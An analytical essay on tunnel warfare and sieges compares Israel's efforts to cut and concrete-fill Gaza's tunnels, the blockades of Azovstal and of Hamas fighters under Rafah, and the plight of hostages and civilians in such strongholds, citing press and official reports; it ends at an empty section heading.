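The army could not destroy every tunnel, so it tried to split the network into isolated sections. A Yahalom company commander told Israel Hayom that engineers first cut the network between north and south, then between east and west. Fighters in one section could no longer send reinforcements underground to another, and troops could trap them in a smaller space. Some fighters held out on dates and canned food until they had to come up.

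This method requires much less searching than destroying the whole tunnel network. Gaza covers about 365 square kilometres, but in the middle it is only six or seven kilometres wide. To separate the north from the south, engineers need to search a strip that long and cut any tunnels that cross it. They then have to hold the strip, or search it again, in case Hamas digs a bypass.

In early 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Y. said that nobody could enter a shaft in Gaza City and come out in Rafah. The claim is plausible, but it may overstate how much the army changed, since some of the local tunnel systems had never been connected. Losing the shorter tunnels linking neighbouring battalions probably hurt Hamas more, because they had let it move men during a battle.

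### Pouring concrete

In 2018, Israel pumped wet cement into Hezbollah's tunnels under the Lebanese border. Spencer thought the method impractical where there were many tunnels, but the Israeli army used it in Gaza for some of the longest and deepest ones. Concrete leaves no cavity to clear out and reuse, although someone can still dig a new passage beside it.

Engineers took three days to pour 12,000 cubic metres into one tunnel that threatened Israeli communities. That volume would fill six kilometres of tunnel with a cross-section of two square metres. Lieutenant Colonel Y. said the work took about 1,000 truckloads and occupied concrete plants across southern Israel. He said the largest pour ever made in the country was about 20,000 cubic metres.

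The Rafah tunnel where Hamas had kept Goldin's body can be used to check that assumption. In December 2025, the army was still deciding whether to fill it, blow it up or keep it for intelligence. JNS's *Israeli forces seal Hamas tunnel used to hold Hadar Goldin* reports that engineers then spent three months filling it with more than 30,000 cubic metres of concrete. Spread over 16 kilometres, that is about 1.9 cubic metres per metre, close to the assumed two. The tunnel also had 80 rooms, so either the passages were narrower than assumed or the engineers left some spaces empty.

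The table compares the materials needed for an average gallery of two square metres:

| Material | For one kilometre | For 600 kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater, if none leaks out | 2,000 cubic metres | 1.2 million cubic metres |
| Concrete | 2,000 cubic metres | 1.2 million cubic metres |
| Liquid explosive | 12 tonnes | 7,200 tonnes |
| Explosive laid by hand | 15 tonnes | 9,000 tonnes |

The 2,000 cubic metres of concrete needed to fill a kilometre of tunnel weigh about 4,800 tonnes, 320 times as much as the explosive that soldiers would lay there by hand. Filling the whole network would take 100,000 truckloads. The work would take 300 days at the speed of the three-day pour, but almost ten years at the average speed of the Rafah operation.

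Funding and concrete production limited how quickly the army could fill tunnels. Israel Hayom's *US takes control of Gaza tunnel operations* (2026) reported in July that the existing concrete plants shut down every week because of budget problems, and that the army had no comprehensive plan for sealing the tunnels it had found and filled them as money became available. The United States was preparing to take over the plants and add four more, partly to supply concrete for a large base for the international force that is supposed to help secure Gaza. According to NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli news site that summarised the report, only two plants were supplying the work, and one northern tunnel had already taken about 20,000 cubic metres of concrete.

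Concrete can also end up in the wrong place. In June 2026, a grey liquid flowed through the streets of Maghazi, a refugee camp in central Gaza, near the line between Israeli-held and Hamas-held territory. Residents told Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency, that they had heard powerful pumps shortly before. Some were trapped in their homes, while others waded in with buckets to collect the liquid for repairs, because Israel had not let cement into Gaza since October 2023. The mayor feared that the liquid would block the sewers or reach the groundwater.

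Israel gave no explanation, but residents told Al Jazeera that the army had been pumping the material into tunnels, which is the most likely cause. Liquid concrete can run out of any open shaft lower than its entry point, and an army that hasn't mapped a tunnel can't know where those shafts are. One local leader said the material did not harden properly, so it may have been a thinner mixture designed to flow a long way.

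### Which tunnels needed destroying

Israeli officers argue that the total length of tunnel destroyed matters less than what was in it. Lieutenant Colonel Y. described four kinds of target to Israel Hayom. He said that cutting the junctions between battalions and brigades stopped Hamas from fighting as an organised force. Without underground command posts, its leaders had nowhere to meet, and without workshops it could not easily make explosives. The army also destroyed the tunnels that Hamas had prepared for attacks on Israel. Spencer agrees that Israel did not need to destroy the hundreds or thousands of small tunnels between buildings, and doubts that it could have.

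Critics reply that the network outlasted more than two years of war against a far stronger army. Daphné Richemond-Barak has called Hamas's survival underground for so long unprecedented. Lieutenant Colonel Y. himself said that Hamas saw holding out as a significant achievement. The battalion commander was certain that Hamas's men were still digging.

The officers have the better case on workshops and command posts. A few men with hand tools can't quickly replace a factory 30 metres down. Their claim about junctions is harder to test, because Hamas was also losing commanders, fighters and territory, and any of these losses could have stopped it from moving battalions.

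But a small group that wants to hide, or to ambush a patrol, doesn't need tunnel junctions. If engineers destroyed 90 per cent of a 600-kilometre network, the remaining 60 kilometres could still hold 300 hiding places of 200 metres each. Israel's war aim was to destroy Hamas as a military force, and attacking the most important tunnels could greatly weaken that force without removing the last armed men. About 200 fighters were still under Israeli-held Rafah when the ceasefire began, according to Israeli and Egyptian officials.

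The army's policy in the territory it holds is much stricter than the argument about important targets would suggest. Lieutenant Colonel Y. said he did not want "a single meter of a functional tunnel" there, because a short one is enough for a raid on an Israeli post. Fabian (2026), in *IDF says troops demolished Hamas tunnel*, reports that in October 2026 engineers blew up and sealed a 1.5-kilometre tunnel that crossed the Yellow Line, which has divided Israeli-held from Hamas-held Gaza since the ceasefire.

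On the Hamas-controlled side of the Yellow Line, Israel can bomb but rarely sends in engineers. Fabian's *IDF ends one-day tunnel demolition operation inside Hamas-controlled part of Gaza* describes an exception in November 2026. The army said Hamas was repairing a tunnel in central Gaza that ran under the line and could be used to attack Israeli troops. Reservists and engineers crossed the line, told residents to stay away and demolished a section of the tunnel. They withdrew the next morning.

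## Cutting supply and waiting: Azovstal and Rafah

Instead of searching or demolishing a tunnel network, an attacker can surround it, cut off its supplies and wait for them to run out. This avoids much of the underground fighting, but a well-stocked garrison can hold out for months, and few besiegers can wait indefinitely. In spring 2022, Russian forces blockaded Ukrainian troops under the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol, and the garrison surrendered on orders from Kyiv after about four weeks. In October 2025, a ceasefire left a group of Hamas fighters under a part of Rafah that Israel controlled. Some were still underground four months later, and accounts differ over how many died and how many escaped.

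### How long the stocks last

Water, fuel and food rarely run out at the same time, and the first to run out limits how long a garrison can last. A garrison of 200 might need three litres of water and 0.6 kilograms of food per person a day, plus 40 litres of fuel a day for a generator to run fans and lights. These rates are assumptions, and people who dig or fight in hot tunnels need more water.

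| Item | Stock | Daily use | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 18,000 litres | 600 litres | 30 days |
| Generator fuel | 1,800 litres | 40 litres | 45 days |
| Food | 7,200 kilograms | 120 kilograms | 60 days |

Water often runs out first because it is heavy to store. In this example, a day's water for one person weighs five times as much as the food. A person can live for weeks without food but usually only a few days without water. If the commander halves the water ration on the first day, the water lasts 60 days and the fuel runs out first, although thirst would weaken the defenders long before then.

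Even a small leak in the blockade can greatly extend how long the defenders' water lasts. With a stock of S litres, N defenders who each drink c litres a day, and r litres of new water a day, the water lasts S ÷ (N × c − r) days. If a garrison drinks 600 litres a day and has a 30-day stock, 15 couriers who each bring in a 20-litre can every night add 300 litres a day, and the water lasts 60 days. With 30 couriers, the garrison receives as much water as it drinks and never runs out.

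Killing defenders can prolong a siege too. If half of the 200 die on the tenth day, the survivors have 12,000 litres left and drink 300 a day, so they can last another 40 days instead of 20. Wounded defenders strain the garrison more than dead ones, because they still drink, use up medicine and need others to look after them.

The besieger has to guess most of these numbers. If it estimates that 100 to 300 defenders have 12,000 to 24,000 litres of water, the supply could last from 13 to 80 days.

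### The garrison at Azovstal

The Azovstal plant covers 11 square kilometres beside the Sea of Azov, according to MPR News' *Ukraine working to pull last fighters from Mariupol mill* (2022). Its owner reportedly said the Cold War shelters underneath could hold up to 4,000 people and had food and water for about three weeks. When Russia invaded in February 2022, workers and their families moved into the shelters. Russian forces surrounded Mariupol in the first days of March. As they took the city, the Azov Regiment, marines, border guards and police fell back to the plant.

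The Modern War Institute estimates that about 3,000 defenders faced 20,000 attackers. Other estimates for the whole battle are 3,500 to 4,400 defenders and 14,000 attackers. In mid-April, Russia said that more than 1,000 marines had surrendered at another steelworks in the city. Some of their comrades broke out and reached Azovstal, which soon became the last Ukrainian position in the city.

Food for 4,000 people for three weeks is 84,000 daily rations. If 2,500 fighters and 1,000 civilians were in the plant by mid-April, a full stock would have lasted them 24 days, or 48 on half rations. But the civilians had been eating from it since early March, and the fighters had brought in some supplies. Even someone who knew what the shelters originally held could therefore have been wrong by weeks about how long the garrison could hold out.

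The defenders' own statements were no better a guide to how long they could hold out. On 20 April, Major Serhii Volynskyi, who commanded the marines, said in a video that his men might have only days or hours left, but they held out for almost four more weeks.

### The blockade from 21 April

The next day, in a televised meeting, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, told President Vladimir Putin that more than 2,000 fighters remained in the plant and that it would take three or four days to finish there. Putin called off the assault. He said there was no need to climb into the catacombs and ordered the army to block the area so tightly that a fly could not get through.

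A cordon was more practical at Azovstal than at Tora Bora, where fighters could walk out over the mountains in several directions. A square with the plant's area, 11 square kilometres, has a perimeter of about 13 kilometres, a third of the distance around the Tora Bora battlefield, and the sea lay along one side of the plant. In early May, American defence officials estimated that most of the Russian troops had left Mariupol and about 2,000 remained. If all of them had guarded the perimeter in three shifts, there would have been a man on duty about every 20 metres.

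Russian aircraft, ships and artillery kept bombarding the plant during the blockade, and in late April the defenders said that bombs had hit their underground field hospital. After the first civilians were evacuated at the start of May, Ukrainian commanders reported that Russian infantry was attacking again and had entered the grounds. The Russian government denied that it had resumed the assault. The siege is a poor test of what a blockade can do by itself, because the bombing and ground attacks used up the garrison's ammunition and added to its wounded.

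By early May, officers inside reported several hundred wounded. Surgeons worked in a bunker with little medicine and amputated limbs that a normal hospital might have saved. Medicine probably ran critically short well before food, because a garrison can ration food, but a man with an infected wound may need antibiotics at once.

### Helicopters and satellite internet

Russian troops held the land around Mariupol and Russian ships controlled the sea, so Ukraine could reach the plant only by air. The military intelligence directorate sent Mi-8 transport helicopters over 60 miles (about 100 kilometres) of enemy-held territory, according to a first-hand account in TWZ. The crews flew fast and low to stay below Russian radar.

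Kyrylo Budanov, who headed the directorate, said in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Daring Helicopter Missions Into Russian-Occupied Mariupol* that sixteen helicopters flew seven missions, usually in pairs and once in a group of four. They brought in arms, ammunition, medicine, food and 72 more Azov fighters, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Defense Intelligence*, and took out some of the wounded. One man on the evacuation list was a junior sergeant who had lost his left leg to mortar fire.

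The first four missions lost no helicopters. Russian forces then shot down one on the fifth mission and one on the seventh, and destroyed a third that was coming to the rescue. Petrenko (2022) also puts the loss at three or more. The last three missions probably involved six to eight helicopters, excluding the rescue aircraft, so a quarter to a third of them were shot down. Each flight was riskier than the one before because Russian air defence crews had become aware of the missions, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by the Daily Herald.

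The flights could never have fed the garrison. If each helicopter carried two tonnes, all 16 carried 32 tonnes, or about four days of water or three weeks of food for 2,500 people at the rates used above. The flights were much more useful for light cargo, such as medicine, anti-tank missiles and a satellite internet terminal, which came on one of the first flights.

With that terminal, the officers could still take orders from Kyiv and reach the public. They posted videos, gave a press conference from the bunkers in May and appealed to foreign governments to arrange their rescue, while their families campaigned abroad. The publicity made it harder for either government to forget the people in the plant, though it didn't bring a relief force.

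### The surrender and the prisoners

On 16 May, the Ukrainian general staff announced that it had ordered the garrison's commanders to save their soldiers' lives and that the garrison had completed its mission. More than 260 fighters came out that day, some of them severely wounded, and the Russians took them to two towns held by Russian-backed separatists. MPR News notes that Russia called it a mass surrender, while Ukraine avoided the word.

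The last defenders left on 20 May, 29 days after Putin's order and 12 weeks after the invasion began. Russia counted 2,439 prisoners from the plant, close to the 2,500 that Ukrainians usually give. Shoigu's estimate of more than 2,000 was therefore reasonable. His forecast of three or four days may have been too optimistic, but Russia never carried out the full assault he had in mind.

Ukrainian officials told the families that the men would come home through prisoner exchanges. In July 2022, an explosion at a prison in Olenivka, in Russian-held territory, killed about 50 prisoners from Mariupol. Russia blamed a Ukrainian rocket, Ukraine blamed Russia, and the United Nations human rights chief later rejected the Russian explanation. In September, Russia released 215 prisoners, including the garrison's senior commanders, for 55 Russian soldiers and Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician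 close to Putin. Later exchanges freed many more. Russia put others on trial, and hundreds were still captive three years after the surrender.

### The Hamas fighters under Rafah

The siege in Rafah began almost by accident. Under the ceasefire of 10 October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew to the Yellow Line, which left eastern Rafah on the Israeli side. According to The Media Line's *Hamas Fighters Trapped in Rafah Tunnels*, some Hamas fighters were underground at the time, and their usual exits now opened into ground that Israeli soldiers patrolled.

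They had lived in those tunnels, on and off, for about two years. Hamas sources quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *‘Some Took Part in Israeli Captive Handover’* say the men surfaced during the November 2023 truce and went back down when the fighting resumed. During the early 2025 truce, they travelled to Khan Younis, met their commanders and helped to hand over Israeli captives, then returned to Rafah through the tunnels. If that account is right, a usable underground route between the two cities existed only months before the siege. The account also undermines the Israeli army's 2024 claim, reported in Ynet's *IDF reports near-total defeat of Hamas' Rafah Brigade*, that the brigade was almost completely defeated.

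Nobody knew exactly how many men were there. The Media Line gives an Israeli estimate of 100 to 200, while other Israeli and American officials said about 200 and some reports gave figures as high as 300. On 27 November, a Hamas official put the number at 60 to 80, according to The New Arab's *Israel says it killed 40 Hamas fighters trapped in tunnels* (2025). He may have been counting only the men still alive and underground by then.

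The men had prepared for a long stay, but they also depended on deliveries. During the war, Hamas used couriers to carry food, water and handwritten orders between tunnels. The couriers were mostly unarmed older men, sometimes with donkey carts, who could pass for civilians. After the ceasefire, a man with a donkey cart on the Israeli side of the Yellow Line stood out, and the deliveries stopped.

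Israeli troops later found notes written by some of the fighters, and Ynet's *The terrorist diaries* reproduces extracts that the army released. "Only seven dates remained for the day," one man wrote in late October. "There is water only for tomorrow." Another wrote that he could no longer bear the thirst. The writer of a third note was on his fifth day without food and had a litre and a half of water, but he was pleased because his comrades had just attacked a tank and two armoured carriers.

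The army chose which notes to publish, and it wanted to show that Hamas had abandoned its men. Still, a prisoner captured in November gave a similar account, saying that his group had gone out to look for food and water. The notes are less useful for predicting how long the fighters as a whole could last. A group with one day's water in late October could not have survived into the new year without finding more, yet men were still coming out of the Rafah tunnels in February. Some groups must have had much larger stocks or another source of water, such as a well, a broken pipe or a courier who got through.

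### Lost contact and failed talks

On 23 November, Hamas announced that it had lost all communication with the fighters, according to Al Manassa's *Hamas loses contact with fighters besieged in Rafah tunnels* (2025). Within days, The Media Line wrote that Hamas had apparently regained some contact, although it was unclear how. Hamas also had a reason to emphasise the danger to its men, since it was asking Egypt, Qatar and Turkey to press Israel to let them go.

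Negotiators tried several ways to get the fighters out. The Israeli chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said in early November that he would consider letting them leave in exchange for Hadar Goldin's body. Several ministers objected, and the prime minister's office denied that there was any such deal. Hamas returned the body anyway. Israel and the United States then discussed deporting the fighters, but Ynet reported that no country would take them, not even Turkey or Qatar. Egypt proposed that they hand over their weapons, reveal where their tunnels were and go to the part of Gaza that Hamas controlled.

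Accounts of what Hamas would accept contradict each other. The Media Line's sources said that the men might disarm but would refuse exile. Sources quoted in Hendawi's *Scores of Hamas fighters escape from tunnels in Israeli-held part of Gaza*, an article in the Emirati newspaper The National, said that Hamas had itself offered exile and that Israel had insisted on unconditional surrender. A senior Hamas official publicly ruled out any surrender or handover of weapons.

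Dnevni avaz's *Izraelska vojska objavila da je ubila četrdesetak boraca Hamasa* reports that the American envoy Steve Witkoff called a deal in Rafah a test for disarming Hamas throughout Gaza. Hamas had refused to disarm, so a surrender in Rafah would have weakened its position. Israeli ministers did not want to be seen letting armed enemies walk free. The United States reportedly pressed Israel not to kill the men, and some Israeli officials worried that collapsing occupied tunnels would count as breaking the ceasefire. The army could postpone that question as long as hunger and thirst were forcing the men out.

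### How many died and how many escaped

On the morning of 21 November, an Israeli soldier watching camera footage noticed several people in an area that was supposed to be empty. Seventeen fighters had come out of a tunnel. Over the next 24 hours, Israeli forces killed 11 and captured six. According to Ynet's *Surrounded and out of supplies*, one prisoner said that about 30 men had been in the tunnel with ten bodies. More than half of the living had therefore risked coming out at once.

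The army's totals are inconsistent. On 30 November, it said it had killed more than 40 fighters from the tunnels in the past week. On 4 December, it gave the same figure for the whole period since the ceasefire, according to TPS-IL (2025). The second claim is more plausible, since Ynet had reported just over 20 deaths in the busiest week of November, and Hendawi cites an Israeli total of 34 on 30 November. Among the dead were the commander of the East Rafah battalion and the son of Ghazi Hamad, one of Hamas's political leaders.

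By late December, the army believed that only several dozen men were left and that it had killed or captured most of the others. But on 3 December, Hendawi's unnamed sources had said that 200 to 300 fighters had escaped in the previous week alone. They said Hamas had repaired damaged tunnels so that some could come up in Khan Younis, and had bribed members of Israeli-backed militias to let others pass and guide them across the Yellow Line.

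That number is almost certainly too high. L'Orient Today's *Scores of Hamas fighters escaped Rafah tunnels in the last week* points out that it equals the total thought to have been in the tunnels, which leaves no room for the dead and the prisoners. It is also several times the 60 to 80 men that the Hamas official believed were still there at the start of that week. Israeli troops also kept meeting fighters afterwards, which would not have happened if everyone had left. On 30 January 2026, eight men came out in eastern Rafah and an air strike killed at least three, according to JNS's *IAF kills terrorists emerging from tunnel in Rafah*. Troops searching for the rest captured a senior commander of the East Rafah battalion, and in February they killed four more men who came out of a shaft shooting.

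But the army's account also has a gap. Suppose that by late December it had killed 40 men and captured 15, and that another 40 were still underground. That makes 95, which is nearly everyone if 100 were there at the start, but if there were 200, more than 100 are unaccounted for. Some probably died in collapsed galleries or of their wounds, the army may have killed others in December without announcing it, and some may well have escaped.

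Both escape routes in Hendawi's article are believable on a smaller scale. The fighters had used tunnels to and from Khan Younis earlier in the year, although prisoners told interrogators that air strikes now kept them from moving between tunnels, according to JNS's *IDF slays four terrorists in exchange of fire in Gaza’s Rafah area*. The militias were a weak part of the cordon for much the same reason as the Afghan guards at Tora Bora, because their members might have to live near Hamas after the Israelis left. On 4 December, the day after Hendawi's article, the best-known militia leader in Rafah, Yasser Abu Shabab, died in a shooting. An analyst quoted by FDD (2025), an American research institute strongly critical of Hamas, took his death as a sign that the militias could not seriously weaken Hamas on their own.

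Neither side appears to have published a final tally. The closest is Israel National News' *IDF concludes operation area near Rafah 'yellow line'*, which reports that the army's 7th Brigade had finished about three months of work near Rafah in early 2026 and had killed "dozens" of fighters in tunnels. It gives no number of prisoners, bodies found or men still missing. The evidence supports only that at least 50 fighters died or were taken prisoner, and that an unknown number, more likely dozens than hundreds, escaped.

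### What brought each siege to an end

Azovstal fell all at once because the garrison still had a working chain of command. The general staff's order reached the officers, and almost 2,500 people came out within five days. By then the garrison had little to gain by holding on. In March, it had kept Russian troops away from other fronts while Kyiv was in danger, which Time gives as the main reason for supporting it. By May, Russia had withdrawn from around Kyiv and moved most of its troops out of Mariupol, and no relief force was coming.

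The siege of Rafah broke up into many small ones. Men came out when their own group ran short of water, and each group had to decide without knowing what had happened to the others. If Hamas had agreed to a surrender, it might not have been able to tell the groups. A besieger normally wants to cut a garrison's communications to stop it from coordinating attacks or receiving intelligence, but those links may be the quickest way to end the siege. At Azovstal, the satellite connection helped the defenders keep fighting for weeks and later helped get them out.

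The terms offered mattered too. The Azovstal fighters had reason to hope for an exchange, because Ukraine held Russian prisoners and the two countries were already trading them. Hamas had just released its last living Israeli captives and had little left to trade. Israel offered Hamas's fighters imprisonment, perhaps for life. Several in Rafah chose to run for the Yellow Line, even though Israel was watching for them with aircraft and cameras.

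Neither blockade was complete. At Azovstal, helicopters got through in small numbers and at great risk, and everybody involved knew the flights could not last. Russia could see the helicopters once it learned where to look, and shooting down a few made further flights very hard to justify. Around Rafah, any movement of people or supplies through the blockade was hidden. Drones could watch the known shafts, but they could not see Hamas repairing a gallery from the far end or a militiaman taking a bribe. This made the siege harder to judge, because a sharp fall in the number of men coming out could mean that they were dead, well supplied or gone.

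### What waiting cost the besieger

By calling off the full assault on Azovstal, Putin probably saved many Russian soldiers' lives, and he could send troops north to the battle for the Donbas region while a smaller force kept the garrison penned in. The army lost little by this, because it already held the rest of the city and the land route to Crimea and did not urgently need the ruined plant. The siege had strained the army most in the earlier weeks, when, according to Time, the defenders were tying down tens of thousands of Russian troops. That figure is higher than the usual estimates of 14,000 to 20,000 attackers, but by any of these figures Russia used several soldiers for each defender.

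Israel's siege involved far fewer fighters but still took up much of the army's attention. Two infantry brigades, Golani and Nahal, worked with engineers, drones and a room of soldiers watching cameras around the clock. At the end of November, the Golani commander told Ynet (*IDF destroying Rafah tunnels mile by mile*) that the work might take "a few days or weeks", but it went on for more than two months. The same article reports that troops destroyed miles of tunnel in a week, while i24NEWS reports hundreds of metres in a month for what appears to be the same work, with the same 60 targets.

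Israel lost soldiers while it waited. On 19 October, men from a tunnel in Rafah killed two Israeli soldiers and severely wounded a third, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Israel-Hamas War*. Israel answered with strikes on more than 100 targets, including tunnels it had avoided while they might hold living hostages. Nine days later, an engineering reservist died at a tunnel shaft. Together these incidents nearly ended the ceasefire in its first month.

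The standoff also harmed diplomacy. The hundred or so hungry men had no chance of retaking Rafah, but the governments on both sides spent weeks arguing over what to do with them. Hendawi lists the standoff among the obstacles to the second phase of the peace plan, in which Hamas was supposed to disarm and an international force was to enter Gaza. While the talks dragged on, Hamas kept rebuilding on its own side of the Yellow Line.

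Despite these drawbacks, each man who surrendered could help troops find the next tunnel. The Media Line's *Israeli Military Destroys Underground Terrorist Hub in Rafah* reports that in another operation in Rafah, Hamas members who had surrendered told interrogators enough to lead troops to a large underground structure. A policy that made surrender more attractive might therefore have shortened both the search and the siege.

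## Hostages and civilians inside the stronghold

Workers' families shared the bunkers at Azovstal with the garrison, and for two years Hamas kept Israeli hostages in some of the tunnels that Israel was trying to destroy. Captives and sheltering civilians make every method of attack harder to use, and they may also give the defenders something to trade.

### How each method of attack changes

Bombs, water and smoke can't be confined to the fighters in a stronghold. An attacker may know which room a commander uses but not who is in the next one, and blast and gases can kill people in galleries that a bomb leaves standing. Water and smoke go wherever the passages lead, and sealing an entrance traps everyone behind it.

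Soldiers who go in can at least see whom they are shooting at, but they have little time to decide and make mistakes even in daylight. In December 2023, Israeli troops on the surface in Gaza shot dead three hostages who were holding a white flag. The men had also written an SOS sign with leftover food, according to the BBC report *Israel Gaza*. Israeli officials admitted the shooting broke the army's rules of engagement.

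A blockade can starve the captives first, because the defenders decide who eats. Suppose a stronghold has 6,000 daily rations for 150 fighters and 50 captives. If everyone eats equally, the food lasts 30 days. If the fighters stop feeding the captives, it lasts 40. It also lasts 40 days if the besieger persuades the fighters to release the captives on the first day. Securing a release may therefore mean a longer wait for the garrison to surrender, but it lets the besieger use force with less risk of killing noncombatants.

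### The places Israel avoided in Gaza

Hamas and its allies took 251 hostages on 7 October 2023. An Israeli engineering commander told Israel Hayom that his troops stayed out of some areas because a cornered kidnapper could easily kill his hostage. He said the houses still standing in Gaza showed where hostages had been, since the army had not struck there "above ground or below".

Hamas apparently noticed this. Israel National News relays a report by the journalist Avishai Grinzaig that the army had marked "protected compounds" in southern Gaza and that Hamas fighters used them as bases. He reported that about 12 soldiers died in attacks launched from an area that held one hostage. This is one journalist's account, and the military censor's clearing it for publication doesn't confirm it, but it fits what the engineering commander said.

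Hostages gave no such protection when the army didn't suspect they were there. On 14 February 2024, Israeli aircraft bombed an underground site in Khan Younis to kill Hamas commanders. Six months later, soldiers found the bodies of six hostages and six Hamas men in a tunnel nearby. Only the hostages had gunshot wounds. According to Ynet's *6 hostages likely executed in response to IDF airstrike, investigation finds*, toxic gases from the strike had seeped into the tunnel and killed the captors.

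The IDF's *Summary of the Investigation Regarding the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2024) concluded that the captors had most probably shot the hostages around the time of the strike, but could not rule out that the hostages were already dead when they were shot. The IDF said it would have cancelled the strike if it had suspected that hostages were there. Its headquarters for hostages and missing persons had not needed to approve the attack, because nobody had linked the site to hostages. Afterwards, the IDF required that headquarters to approve any strike that met certain unpublished criteria.

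### Six deaths in a Rafah tunnel

Six other hostages died in Rafah in August 2024, this time as ground troops approached. On 15 August, Israel's 162nd Division attacked a Hamas battalion in the Tel al-Sultan district and found a large tunnel system. The Israeli army (IDF 2024) later reported that planners had rated the chance of hostages being there as "medium to low" but had told the troops to act as if there were some.

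On 27 August, the troops came across one hostage, Qaid Farhan Alkadi, alone in an underground compound. They had no intelligence that he was there. They stopped for 24 hours to consider whether others might be nearby, but Alkadi knew of none, and they resumed work. Guards shot the six on about 29 August, according to pathologists. The soldiers found the shaft on 30 August and the bodies on 31 August.

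The guards had therefore acted before the soldiers knew where the entrance was. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF probe*, the army believes the guards had seen troops approaching. Soldiers killed two gunmen fleeing the tunnels on 30 August, and these were probably the killers. Nobody who was in the tunnel has given an account, so the motive is inferred from the timing, but Hamas's own statements support the inference. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that Hamas's armed wing announced days later that guards had received "new instructions" for what to do if Israeli troops came near. The armed wing had issued these instructions after Israeli forces rescued four hostages from Nuseirat, in central Gaza, that June. It didn't describe the instructions or admit to the killings, and in a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post it blamed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for obstructing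 an exchange.

The army conceded that its advance had a "circumstantial influence" on the guards' decision to kill the six hostages. With better information, it would have avoided the area or operated there very differently, according to Ynet's *IDF presents results of inquiry into deaths of 6 hostages*.

The danger continued to limit Israel's plans. In August 2025, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, warned Netanyahu that taking the rest of Gaza could harm the hostages, according to a Reuters report summarised by the Council on Foreign Relations. An officer in the Yahalom engineers told Israel Hayom that his unit developed a combination of methods that month to protect hostages in the tunnels while its soldiers killed the fighters or pushed them back. He said no hostages died in underground operations, largely because of these methods. He was describing his own unit's work and kept most details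 secret.

### How the hostages came home

*A look at the hostages left in Gaza, by the numbers* (Associated Press, 2025) counts 160 hostages released alive in exchanges or other deals and 8 rescued. Its total of 255 hostages includes four held since before October 2023, two of whom were soldiers who had died in 2014. At least six of the eight rescued hostages were in apartment buildings. Another, Alkadi, was in a tunnel, where soldiers found him by chance.

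Soldiers were more successful at recovering the dead. By November 2025, they had retrieved 51 bodies, while deals had returned 30, according to WTOP's *A look at the hostages left in Gaza, by the numbers* (2025). They recovered the last body in January 2026. In all, 87 of the 255 came back dead, including some who were already dead when Hamas took them.

Israelis still disagree about whether the fighting helped the hostages. Herzi Halevi, the military's chief of staff in 2024, argued that combat advanced their return. The main group representing their families responded to the Rafah inquiry by saying that "military pressure kills hostages". These claims can both be true, since pressure may have pushed Hamas towards a deal while making each guard more likely to shoot the hostages. The figures show that raids alone would have freed very few people, but they can't show what Hamas would have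 accepted without a war.

### The evacuation of Azovstal

The roughly 1,000 civilians at Azovstal, by the estimate of Ukraine's human rights ombudsman, could leave only if both armies let them. Soon after Putin ordered the blockade on 21 April 2022, Ukrainian deputy prime minister Iryna Vereshchuk accused Russia of trying to pressure the garrison by deliberately confusing a corridor for civilians with one for surrendering troops, according to the Ukrainian News Agency.

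On 25 April, Russia announced that it would cease fire at 2 p.m. and let workers, women and children leave in any direction. Vereshchuk replied that a corridor announced by only one side offered no security (Treisman, 2022, *Russia says civilians can leave the Mariupol steel plant, but Ukraine disagrees*). Russia also accused the garrison of using the civilians as human shields, which Ukraine denied. That evening, the Russian army said that nobody had left, and it blamed Kyiv (Ebrahimi, 2022, *Moscow accuses Kyiv of foiling Mariupol evacuation*). People did leave within a week, after a neutral escort arrived, so Ukraine's demand for a guarantee seems to have been more than an excuse.

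António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, arranged that escort. He met Putin in Moscow on 26 April, and Putin agreed "in principle" to involve the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), according to UN News' *Russia agrees ‘in principle’ to UN and Red Cross involvement in evacuations* (2022). The ICRC had been passing messages between the two sides since late February. According to the ICRC's *Ukraine*, the two sides had to agree on the time, place and route, and on exactly who could leave. Buses and ambulances set out on 29 April and reached the plant the next morning after a 230-kilometre journey.

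Russian forces screened all the evacuees, while UN and Red Cross staff stayed with them throughout. Bombardment of the plant reportedly resumed soon after the first buses had gone, according to UN News' *Mariupol steel works convoy*. Three convoys reached Ukrainian-held Zaporizhzhia:

| Arrival | People | From the plant itself |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | 127 | Up to 101 |
| 4 May | More than 300 | Not stated |
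| 8 May | 174 | 40 or 51 |

The number of people evacuated from the plant is uncertain. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *101 civilians evacuated from the Mariupol steelworks, UN says* (2022), the UN coordinator speaks first of 101 people from the plant "and other areas", then of 101 leaving its bunkers. For the last convoy, the ICRC gives 51 and Agence France-Presse's *Ukraine war* gives 40. Not counting anyone on the second convoy, the convoys can therefore account for only about 150 of the estimated 1,000. Yet Ukraine announced on 7 May that all women, children and elderly people had left. Either the estimate was much too high or many people went elsewhere, including to Russian-held territory. The ICRC says some left by routes it neither organised nor accompanied.

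If the figures of 1,000 civilians and 2,500 fighters are right, the civilians' departure meant the remaining food could last 40 per cent longer, but the garrison surrendered less than two weeks later.

### Okinawan families in the caves

No neutral organisation arranged a way out for civilians on Okinawa. Japanese soldiers seeking shelter commonly drove women, children and old people out of the caves, according to The Japan Times (2017). Families who stayed risked dying with the soldiers when the Americans used flame and explosives. The army had also blurred the line between soldier and civilian. Ota, Ealey and McLauchlan describe how it recruited schoolboys without any legal basis and how girls served as nurses' aides, some of them in the caves. American soldiers outside a cave had little chance of knowing who was inside.

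Some civilians killed themselves or were killed by relatives. At Chibichiri Gama, a cave near the landing beaches, more than 80 people died this way in early April 1945. The Japan Times writes that soldiers had ordered them to kill themselves. Ota and colleagues put more weight on terror of capture by the Americans, whom soldiers had portrayed as monsters. The difference matters in Japan, where the army's responsibility is a political issue. In 2007, according to *Shattering Jewels*, 110,000 Okinawans protested against censorship of school textbooks on the subject. Aniya, in *The Group Suicides*, calls the deaths coerced. That word fits even where nobody can prove a direct order, since the army had taught people that surrender was worse than death.

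In a nearby cave, Shimuku Gama, about 1,000 people survived. Two men who had lived in Hawaii told the others that the Americans would not kill them, then went out and spoke to the soldiers. The prefecture estimates that about 94,000 civilians died in the battle. Many died after the Japanese army retreated south in late May.

### What the law requires

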